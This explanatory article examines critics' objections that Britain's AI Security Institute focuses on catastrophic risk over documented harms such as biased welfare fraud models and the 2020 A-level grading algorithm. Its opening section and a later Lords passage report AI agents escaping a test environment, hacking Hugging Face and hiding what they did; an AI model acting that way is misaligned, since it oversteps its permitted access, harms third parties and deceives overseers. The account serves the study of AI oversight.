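# Civil-society and AI ethics critiques of the catastrophic-risk focus in government AI institutes

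## Government AI institutes, their remits and their critics

A government AI institute is a state body that tests and researches advanced AI models, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Britain founded the first one, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (also AISI) in February 2025. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar institutes, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

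The British and American institutes concentrate on a few severe dangers, such as AI that helps people build weapons or carry out large cyber-attacks. Digital-rights groups, trade unions, fairness researchers and some independent research institutes object that this focus neglects people whom AI is already hurting. Defenders of the government institutes reply that a small expert body does the most good by specialising, and that other regulators can handle the rest. The two sides have debated this most fully in Britain.

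Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release better ones. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, acknowledged that the term is contested. It also included narrow systems, built for a single task, in AISI's scope if they had "high potential for harm".

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, sudden harm, for example from AI-assisted weapons, major cyber-attacks or systems escaping human control. There are now small, real cases of the behaviour behind the last of these. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the British parliament, describes how agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment in the summer of 2026, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to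 hide what they had done. The breach was nothing like a catastrophe, but people who worry about loss of control worry about the same conduct in a much more capable system.

Documented harms are those AI is already recorded as having caused, such as discrimination, wrongful accusation, surveillance and abusive images. One of Rough's examples is a medical diagnosis tool that works less well for patients from minority ethnic groups, which can happen when the training data includes too few of them. Some harms are both documented and potentially catastrophic. For example, criminals already use AI in cyber-attacks, and a large enough attack would be a catastrophe.

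### What AISI does

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI now sits beside a new AI Taskforce, which Burnham created to use AI for economic growth and better public services.

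The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. One research director runs a laboratory at Oxford and the other came from Google DeepMind. People with this experience know how developers build and test models, but critics suspect that they also bring the developers' view of risk.

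The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, because it has no legal power to demand access. It relies on memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements without the force of a contract, and lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere among its partners. The developer also determines how deeply testers can examine a model. With "black-box" access they can only send it prompts and read its replies, while "white-box" access lets them study its internal workings. Access can also be interrupted for reasons outside Britain's control. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, which regained access after 17 days. Models with open weights are easier to study because anyone can download and run them.

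A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators turn a concern into tasks they can score. To find out how much a model would help a hacker, for example, they can put it in a practice computer network with some tools and a goal, such as reading a protected file, then measure how often it succeeds and how much human help it needs. Other evaluations test the safeguards that developers add to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers try to get past the refusals by hand or with software that generates attacks automatically. Some questions need human subjects, and AISI has run large experiments on how well conversational AI persuades people. AISI's researchers also publish their testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use.

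The results are measurements, not pass-or-fail grades. In one recent cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured that gap at six to ten months. The gap is useful to a government planning its cyber defences because it gives a rough idea of how long only a few companies have a capability before anyone can download it.

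The UK's AI Security Institute gives developers findings about their own models, which they use to repair weak safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also advises British ministers, officials and allied governments on emerging dangers. It publishes part of its work in research papers, blog posts and a periodic report on trends. Ministers reserved some discretion over what to share from the start, writing in 2023 that the institute would share results where it could do so safely and appropriately.

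AISI occasionally reports a finding directly to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. AISI's staff stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, in an exchange reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), and had the letter published that afternoon.

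AISI cannot block a release. The government wrote in the founding paper that AISI "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not use its evaluations to certify any system as safe. AISI's staff can tell a company that a safeguard fails, but the company decides what to do about it.

Parliament could change this. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Rough records that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. Ministers gained a power in 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it by then. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a legal requirement (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*,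 2026). In October Narayan, who had no power to stop a release, urged developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

### How AISI's remit changed

AISI's first remit was wide. In the 2023 paper, the government defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, to anyone from one person to the whole world. It then named four areas for early evaluations: "dual-use capabilities", which serve both good and bad ends, such as knowledge of chemistry or hacking; the security of the systems themselves; loss of control; and "societal impacts", the area at the centre of the later quarrel.

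Under societal impacts, the government listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. It expected AISI to study some of these after a model's release, through data on how people used the model and reports of what went wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, it suggested tools for finding bias in training data and a process for academics and the public to report harms. It also raised the possibility of "sociotechnical" evaluations, which assess an AI system together with its users, its setting and its effects on people.

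The government wrote only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the areas on that list, and it presented many of its other ideas as things AISI "could" or "may" do. The institute's headline mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, suits new dangers better than serious problems that were already well known by 2023, such as biased hiring tools. Still, the paper that ministers presented to Parliament included discrimination and privacy in the institute's work.

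The UK government took bias out of AISI's remit again on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. The accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and with the Home Office through a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle (2025) repeated the exclusion ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, adding that other programmes in the department dealt with bias.

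Kyle also insisted that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Either the 2023 paper had promised attention to societal harms that AISI never made central to its work, or the announcement was a real cut. The written remit shrank in either case, and critics protested at once. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who complained that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias.

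The word "security" in the institute's new name can mislead, because in 2023 the government used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack and theft. The institute's work goes well beyond that. Kyle's letter included the possibility of danger from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed in its remit.

AISI now gives seven examples of its research areas:

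- cyber misuse, or how far AI can assist with cyber-attacks
- safeguards against misuse
- alignment, which means whether systems reliably behave as people intend
- control, or how to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, including whether a system can copy itself or do its own AI research
- human influence, or how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy
- societal resilience as critical sectors adopt AI

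The last two grew out of the 2023 focus on societal impacts, with a different emphasis. The human-rights lawyer Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, noticed that AISI's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes". The new wording matters because a researcher who studies impacts asks what AI does to people, and to which people, while one who studies resilience is more likely to ask whether hospitals and power networks keep working once they depend on AI. But Rachovitsa goes too far in concluding that AISI now deals only with security risks, at least if security means defence against outside attackers. Alignment and human influence don't fit that description, and AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind includes research on how AI affects economic activity.

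The government also kept some present harms in AISI's remit. Fraud and child sexual abuse images are documented harms, and AISI has a team for them. Ministers excluded bias and freedom of speech by name. Privacy and discrimination, both on the 2023 list, are missing from the current examples, but that doesn't prove that nobody at AISI works on them.

AISI's newest tasks continue the direction set in 2025. It is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

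The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations when The Decoder published *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its tests concentrate on "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

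Other countries' institutes have kept broader remits. Rachovitsa quotes the director of South Korea's institute, who responded to the British and American changes by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of institutes. The other members refused at the time, but the network has since dropped "safety" from its name.

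### Who the critics are

Digital-rights groups such as Britain's Open Rights Group campaign on privacy, surveillance and free expression. They object that the remit leaves out the harms that police forces, welfare offices and companies already cause with AI.

Trade unions are concerned with AI in the workplace, where employers use software to recruit, monitor and sometimes dismiss people. They complain that governments have built AI safety policy around developers and technical experts and given workers little say in it.

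Fairness researchers are mostly academics who measure whether automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Many argue that talk of catastrophe draws money and political attention away from injustices they can already measure.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body in London that studies how data and AI affect people and society. In 2023 the government said that AISI's evaluations of societal impacts would build on the work of organisations including the institute. The institute objects that laboratory tests of a model reveal too little about the harm it causes once people use it.

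The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, studies the power of the companies that make AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objects to ministers adding closer work with the defence ministry on frontier models to AISI's remit, whereas the other critics mostly complain about what ministers removed. AI Now regards these models' vulnerability to cyber-attack as a threat to national security in itself.

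## The objection that documented harms are left out

The critics' main complaint predates AISI. In the summer of 2023, the British government was planning an international summit on AI safety and had set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small expert team that later became AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), welcomed the money and attention but insisted that ministers adopt an "expansive" definition of safety that covered the many kinds of harm that arise as AI spreads through society.

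The institute also argued that the same institutional capabilities would probably address both well-documented harms and "putative 'existential' risks." For example, its 18 recommendations would let regulators demand information from developers and examine models before public release. They would also require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, to report to the government, and would create an ombudsman to take up the cases of people harmed by AI decisions. If the institute is right, a government avoids little work by defining safety narrowly, because it needs most of the same capabilities either way.

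### What the critics asked for at the summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Three British groups organised it: Open Rights Group; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the TUC, a federation of 48 trade unions. The signatories included union confederations from several countries, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

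They called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. They said employers were firing workers by algorithm, and lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode. People were subject to biometric surveillance, which identifies them by their faces or bodies, and to "discredited" predictive policing. They also said a handful of large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

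The signatories mostly asked that the communities most exposed to AI harms take part as equals in the summit, which had admitted few of them, and in the work that followed. They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. They did not say what a testing institute should work on.

Twelve civil-society participants who were admitted to the summit came closer to addressing that question in a joint statement on its first day, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so not all of them thought talk of catastrophe was overblown.

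The twelve wrote that there was already "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms. They wanted governments to begin with "real enforcement of existing laws", then add independent testing at every stage of a system's life, legal liability when things go wrong, and new powers for regulators to punish offenders. They also said that any institute that came out of the summit should study AI where people use it and be independent of industry, and that governments should not use its research as a reason to delay rules they could already justify.

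Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave the objection its best-known wording on the same day, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She accepted that AI-assisted cyber-attacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. But she also described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals as well as to humanity.

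Harris's examples apply the word "existential" to individuals rather than to the species. That is fair as a claim about severity, since a wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life. It doesn't settle how to rank the dangers, though, because an engineered pandemic would also be existential for each of its victims, and there would be far more of them. Her examples are a good reason to count documented harms among the dangers, but they don't show how much of a particular institute's time those harms should take.

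Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech, although its successor, CAISI, concentrates on a much narrower range of risks.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' statements amount to an argument of this kind:

1. AI is already harming people whom we can identify.
2. These harms fall hardest on people with the least power, who also find it hardest to get a wrong decision reversed.
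3. Public money and expert staff are limited, so a government that spends them on one danger has less for the others.
4. A government AI institute that omits these harms therefore has its priorities wrong.

Defenders of AISI rarely dispute that the harms are real, but they can question how much priority a harm should get because its victims can be identified. If an AI-assisted attack that would kill 1,000 people in Britain had a one in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and the victims would be no less real because nobody can name them yet. Critics answer that the one in 100 is a guess, while the number of people an existing system has wrongly accused is a matter of record. Both points seem partly right. Records are better evidence than guesses, but a government that acted only on records would never prepare for new threats.

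### Two cases

Critics of AISI's remit often point to the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays much of the cost of childcare for working parents and covers the largest share for the poorest families. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to pick out applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for checking, but Amnesty International found that the official was not told why the score was high.

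The tax authority then applied the law severely. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could cost a family its whole subsidy for the year, and many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The authority wrongly pursued an estimated 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and the count of recognised victims has risen since. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Child protection services took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though the number of removals caused by the debts is disputed.

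A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The scandal strongly supports the critics' argument about power. Families on low incomes received the largest subsidies, so they also faced the largest demands, and having a foreign nationality made an investigation more likely. The scandal is weaker support for their argument about the role of AI, because the wrongful demands began years before the risk model was introduced, and the rule that turned a missing signature into a ruinous debt came from a human interpretation of the law. Bias testing could have exposed the use of nationality but would not have changed that rule.

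The British case is the grading in summer 2020 of A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, mentions it in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), a report for Open Rights Group, as the kind of failure that audits of government algorithms could help to prevent. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in every subject.

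Ofqual's algorithm kept the teachers' ranking of pupils but mostly set aside the predictions. It estimated each school's spread of grades from the school's results over the previous three years and the current pupils' earlier exam results, then assigned those grades in the order of the ranking. As a result, an excellent pupil at a school with few past top grades could miss out on a top grade because of how earlier pupils had done.

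When the results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of teachers' predicted grades, or about 280,000, and had lowered 3.5% by two grades or more. The share of entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 points at state comprehensives. This was partly because Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous, for very small classes, and private schools have more small classes. After four days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teachers' predictions where these were higher.

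Some lowered grades were fair, because teachers had been too optimistic overall. But Ofqual's method was hardest on strong pupils at historically weak schools, who had little chance of proving that their school's record was a bad guide to their own ability. The harm was much easier to undo than in the Netherlands, at least for pupils who hadn't already lost a university place.

More recent evidence from the public sector covers how widely the state uses AI more than who has been hurt. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts over 1,500 public AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and finds that the total value of such agreements grew by more than 800% from 2018 to 2025. No binding rule requires buyers to check a system against human rights law before they sign. Mackenzie-Gray Scott doubts the savings that ministers expect, and notes that the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence of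 higher productivity when it evaluated Microsoft's Copilot.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public-sector tasks by how much they vary and by whether a mistake could violate someone's rights. Routine tasks with low stakes suit AI well. Routine tasks where an error does serious damage are the hardest to judge, because software usually performs them reliably and the people overseeing it gradually stop checking. A fraud check on childcare claims would probably belong in that group.

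Contract values don't measure harm, since a £50 million system may work well. But the figures suggest that many more people than in 2020 now depend on decisions like those in the Dutch and A-level cases, and that few outsiders can check them.

### Reactions to the new name

When Peter Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit in February 2025, the critics could fairly say that the government had broken a promise. Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that AISI had also invited grant applications on such subjects, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce social biases.

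Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, led the protest. Birtwistle accepted that tackling national security risks is an essential duty of government and called quick action on criminal misuse "laudable", UKAuthority reported. But Birtwistle said ministers still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and could see no plan for dealing with bias if AISI did not do it. Birtwistle also warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, pointing to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

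In the same article, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, it would be leaving those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias now and had received no reply when the article appeared.

Birtwistle raised the objection in Parliament on 29 October 2025, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). By then Birtwistle was presenting AISI's narrower scope as one of several examples of deregulation. Parliament had made it easier to take automated decisions about people without their consent. The government had replaced the chair of the competition regulator with a former Amazon executive and told regulators to support economic growth. Many of the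 areas where AI matters most, including recruitment, benefits and tax administration, had no regulator of their own.

Birtwistle also told the committee that, according to legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, data and human rights would not protect most people in practice, because going to court is expensive and they would probably lose. This is better evidence for the critics' point about power than any single scandal, because it covers ordinary complaints that never reach the newspapers.

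### A different complaint from the House of Lords

A year before AISI changed its name, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also called the government's idea of safety too narrow, but its main concern was the economy rather than documented harms. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee concluded that the government had concentrated too much on high-stakes safety and was in danger of missing the economic benefits of AI. It asked for more computing power, help for university spin-out companies and a study of whether Britain should commission its own language model. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, said in ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* that Britain must not miss a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

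The Lords committee wanted more work on immediate dangers, but its list began with cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, while the critics' list begins with discrimination, surveillance and unfair dismissal. AISI's 2025 remit, which included a team on criminal misuse, moved closer to what the committee had asked for and further from the critics' concerns.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted AISI to do more on both societal harms and catastrophic risk. It found that large language models are especially prone to bias, and recommended that AISI develop ways to identify and reduce societal risks and that the government appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the institute. A civil servant had assured the peers that AISI would examine societal harms, which gives critics another reason to feel let down. The committee also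 told AISI to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how AI could lead to a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

The peers' optimism about extreme risks has held up only in part. They thought such catastrophes unlikely within three years, and none has happened. But they also cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet and carry out sophisticated hacks. About two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents did so in an attack on Hugging Face.

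Some people wanted AISI to move even further from what these critics asked for. The Center for Data Innovation published *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) on the day of the renaming. In it, Ayesha Bhatti, who runs the think tank's British and European policy work, called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. She thought AISI was wrong to concentrate on risk at all. Critics of the "narrow" remit therefore wanted different things, and counting them together would be misleading.

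### Whether AISI should handle these harms

Even if documented harms matter as much as the critics say, they still need to show that AISI should work on them. Their argument assumes that one institute's remit should match the priorities of the whole government, but governments usually divide their work among agencies. A vaccine agency can reasonably ignore road deaths if someone else is trying to prevent them.

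Kyle replied directly to this objection in February 2025. He said the department was already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds projects that reduce discrimination in AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance (checking the systems that businesses and public bodies use), so AISI could concentrate on the most serious risks. Ian Hogarth had given the Lords committee a related reason in the previous inquiry, that the national security problems were urgent and should come first.

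The strength of Kyle's reply depends on the arrangements it relies on, and these look poorly funded. The Lords committee put the budget of the Fairness Innovation Challenge at £400,000. AISI now spends £66 million a year, 165 times as much. The comparison is rough because the challenge is a single scheme and other programmes and regulators also work on discrimination, though some of them say they lack the resources to deal with AI. Even so, if Kyle was naming the government's main efforts on bias, those efforts were very small.

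This gives ministers a reason to spend more on bias, but not necessarily through AISI. The critics' own evidence suggests that AISI is a poor choice for much of the work. They say that the harms are well documented and that regulators should enforce the law now. CDT and the other signatories of the 2023 statement warned against waiting for more research, and Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that our understanding of current AI risks is "mature". AISI is a research body whose mission is to prevent surprises, and it cannot order anybody to do anything. Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks for a new authority, independent of government and industry, with the power to enforce the law. AISI is part of central government, so it could not be that authority in its current form.

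The Dutch and A-level cases support the same conclusion. AISI tests frontier models, whereas the Dutch tax authority used a specialised risk model and Ofqual used a statistical formula that involved no machine learning. With its present staff and a similar remit, AISI would not have tested either system. A data protection authority with enough staff, or a duty on Ofqual to publish and test its method well before results day, could have done far more good.

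Critics have a stronger argument for involving AISI, based on how AI reaches its users. Many businesses that screen job applicants with AI now buy tools that run on another company's large language model. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a tendency to discriminate in such a model "will proliferate down" into every product built on it, and that the businesses using those products can't audit the model and may lack the technical knowledge to try. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to a similar problem in 2023, when it said that many regulators can examine a technology only once somebody sells or uses it. AISI is the one British public body that regularly studies these models before release, so it could catch problems that individual employers would miss.

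Other witnesses before the human rights committee described harms caused directly by general-purpose models. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told it about a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot what it knew about him. The chatbot falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third, though it gave the right town and roughly the right ages for the children. When he complained to the company, he got little response. This documented harm has a named victim and came from the type of model that AISI tests.

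Testing such models for bias would not always be expensive. For example, a researcher can give a model identical CVs under different names and compare the scores. But a fair result on CVs doesn't show that the same model will be fair when it summarises police reports. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told the Lords committee that complex social issues are difficult, "and frankly impossible", to quantify or evaluate robustly. A poor test could also do harm if an employer took a good score as proof that its recruitment was lawful.

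The objection therefore supports a small change to AISI's remit better than a large one. AISI could measure bias in the frontier models it already studies and pass the results to the regulators responsible for equality and data protection. It is not as well placed to check welfare software, workplace monitoring or exam grades. The two programmes named in Kyle's letter do not meet this smaller demand, because neither has AISI's access to unreleased models.

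## The objection that testing models in isolation misses harm in use

Some critics also dispute how AISI tests models, so they would still object if ministers put bias back into its remit. AISI mostly examines a model apart from the people and organisations that will use it. Critics argue that the harm an AI system does depends on what it is used for, whom it is used on, and what chance there is to correct mistakes, so a test that leaves these out will miss much of the harm.

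Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made this argument for the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, two months before the Bletchley summit. They wrote that risk depends on where an organisation deploys a system as well as on the system's technical capability. A system far behind the frontier, like the risk model in the Dutch childcare scandal, can do unexpected damage in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects.

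The objection is about the evidence that tests provide, so it doesn't depend on which harms matter most. Someone who worries only about bioweapons can still ask whether a model's score when tested in isolation predicts what a terrorist could do with the model.

### What a capability test can detect

Capability tests are the evaluations that measure what a model can do, and the simplest of them is a written exam with nobody involved except the evaluators. One published example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Evaluators work roughly like this:

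1. They choose a danger, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon.
2. They turn it into questions they can mark. They ask about related knowledge instead of the weapon itself, partly so that the test doesn't become a manual.
3. They put the questions to the model, ideally in several wordings, because a small change in a prompt can change the answer.
4. They work out a score and compare it with the scores of other models or of human experts.

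Evaluators can run such a test before release, repeat it on every new version and notice when scores start to rise. But a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. It doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the model's advice in a real laboratory, whether the developer's filters would block the question, or whether anyone would try. A low score is not fully reassuring either, since a better prompt might have produced a better answer.

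AISI's practice computer networks come closer to real conditions, but they have no hospital patients waiting behind them.

### What a sociotechnical evaluation adds

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at the AI developer Google DeepMind, proposed a detailed alternative in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). It divides safety evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

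Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators count how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the users are and whether the product labels its text as machine-made. At the systemic layer, they ask whether public knowledge or trust in the media is changing, which depends partly on whether a country has trusted fact-checkers. Results can differ between layers, since a more accurate model may mislead more people than an error-prone one if its users check its work less.

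Weidinger and colleagues took the idea from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a system by examining each component and adding up the results. This method suited plants where workers handled dangerous materials under fixed procedures. It works badly where people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a test of the human interaction layer in 2024, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes. It deals with over-reliance, or people trusting a system more than it deserves, and would go roughly like this:

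1. The evaluators choose a setting, in this case a recruiter who picks a candidate with help from a language model.
2. They use hiring data from which they already know the better choice, and include cases where the model gives bad advice.
3. They record the whole exchange, including how many follow-up questions the recruiter asks.
4. They measure how far the model's scores moved the recruiter's decision when the model was right and when it was wrong.

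Testing a model alone cannot reveal the danger that a recruiter will follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice. To study systemic impact as well, evaluators would have to observe real employers for months, compare whom they hired before and after adopting the model, and ask rejected applicants whether anyone had explained the decision.

The results of studies like this may not hold for other recruiters, software or versions of the model, and the developer may have replaced the tested version before the evaluators finish. Some harms also cannot be studied this way, since researchers cannot let volunteers release a pathogen to see what happens. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system's direct effects on society may not be known until people are using it, although forecasts and experience with similar technologies give early clues. They call capability evaluation critical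 but insufficient.

For their survey, they collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and sorted the evaluations by layer. Most tested the capability layer, and few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Of the evaluations, 83 tested whether models misrepresent or insult particular groups, but many covered only binary gender or skin colour, and 60 looked only at text. The survey is three years old and may have missed work that they and their reviewers didn't know about. Researchers still use the framework, for example in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about why people disagree when they label data for AI.

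### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office buys a screening tool that runs on a general-purpose language model and puts 100,000 claims through it, 80,000 from one group of people and 20,000 from another. In both groups, one claim in 100 is fraudulent. The tool catches 80% of the fraud, but it also wrongly flags 3% of honest claimants in the larger group and 6% in the smaller one, perhaps because people in the smaller group more often work irregular hours, which makes their payslips look odd. The results are as follows.

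| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Honest claims | 79,200 | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,376 | 1,188 | 3,564 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 21% | 12% | 18% |

The tool correctly classifies 96,236 claims, so its supplier can truthfully advertise about 96% accuracy. A tool that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time. Only 800 of the 4,364 people the tool flags, or about 18%, are guilty. The smaller group makes up a fifth of claimants but a third of those wrongly flagged.

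The 18% is low mostly because fraud is rare among these claimants, and it is not a property of the model itself. If the office used the same tool, with the same error rates, on claims of which 10% were fraudulent, about 71% of the people it flagged would be guilty. Closing the gap between the groups, so that the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest people in both, would raise the share who are guilty only to 21%.

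The harm also depends on the staff. If officials review every flag and clear 90% of the honest claimants, 356 innocent people are left under suspicion. If they trust the advertised 96%, look less carefully and clear only half, the same software leaves 1,782 under suspicion. The office's rules matter too, since a letter asking for another payslip does far less damage than immediately stopping someone's rent money.

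Testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities would not reveal any of this. The office would still accuse 3,564 honest people even if the model performed very poorly at hacking and could not answer questions about pathogens.

Some laboratory tests would still help. An evaluator could run the tool on old claims whose outcomes the office knows, and would probably find the gap between 3% and 6%. Weidinger and colleagues would class that as a capability evaluation, because it involves no users. So the example is a stronger objection to testing only the general model than to laboratory testing in general. The test would depend on the office's own records, which can mislead. If investigators missed more of the fraud in the larger group, some of the tool's correct flags there would look like errors, and the tool would seem somewhat fairer than it is.

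### What evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute

For *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the literature on testing foundation models and interviewed 16 experts. Four worked for companies that develop these models, four for independent evaluation organisations, and eight in universities and civil society.

Thirteen of the 16 agreed that an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove it safe. Several found it hard to say what test results on weapons or bias meant for real use. A model may pass a test for openly racist statements and still judge people by their dialect. A company that wants to build a product on a model can seldom find an evaluation relevant to its purpose.

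The institute also found that evaluators rarely involve the communities a system is likely to affect, and 12 interviewees agreed. Independent evaluators told the researchers that their clients had never asked them to. Test results also go out of date. A customer who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on their own data, can unintentionally undo its safety features. Companies seldom slowed development much, let alone stopped it, even when tests found significant risks.

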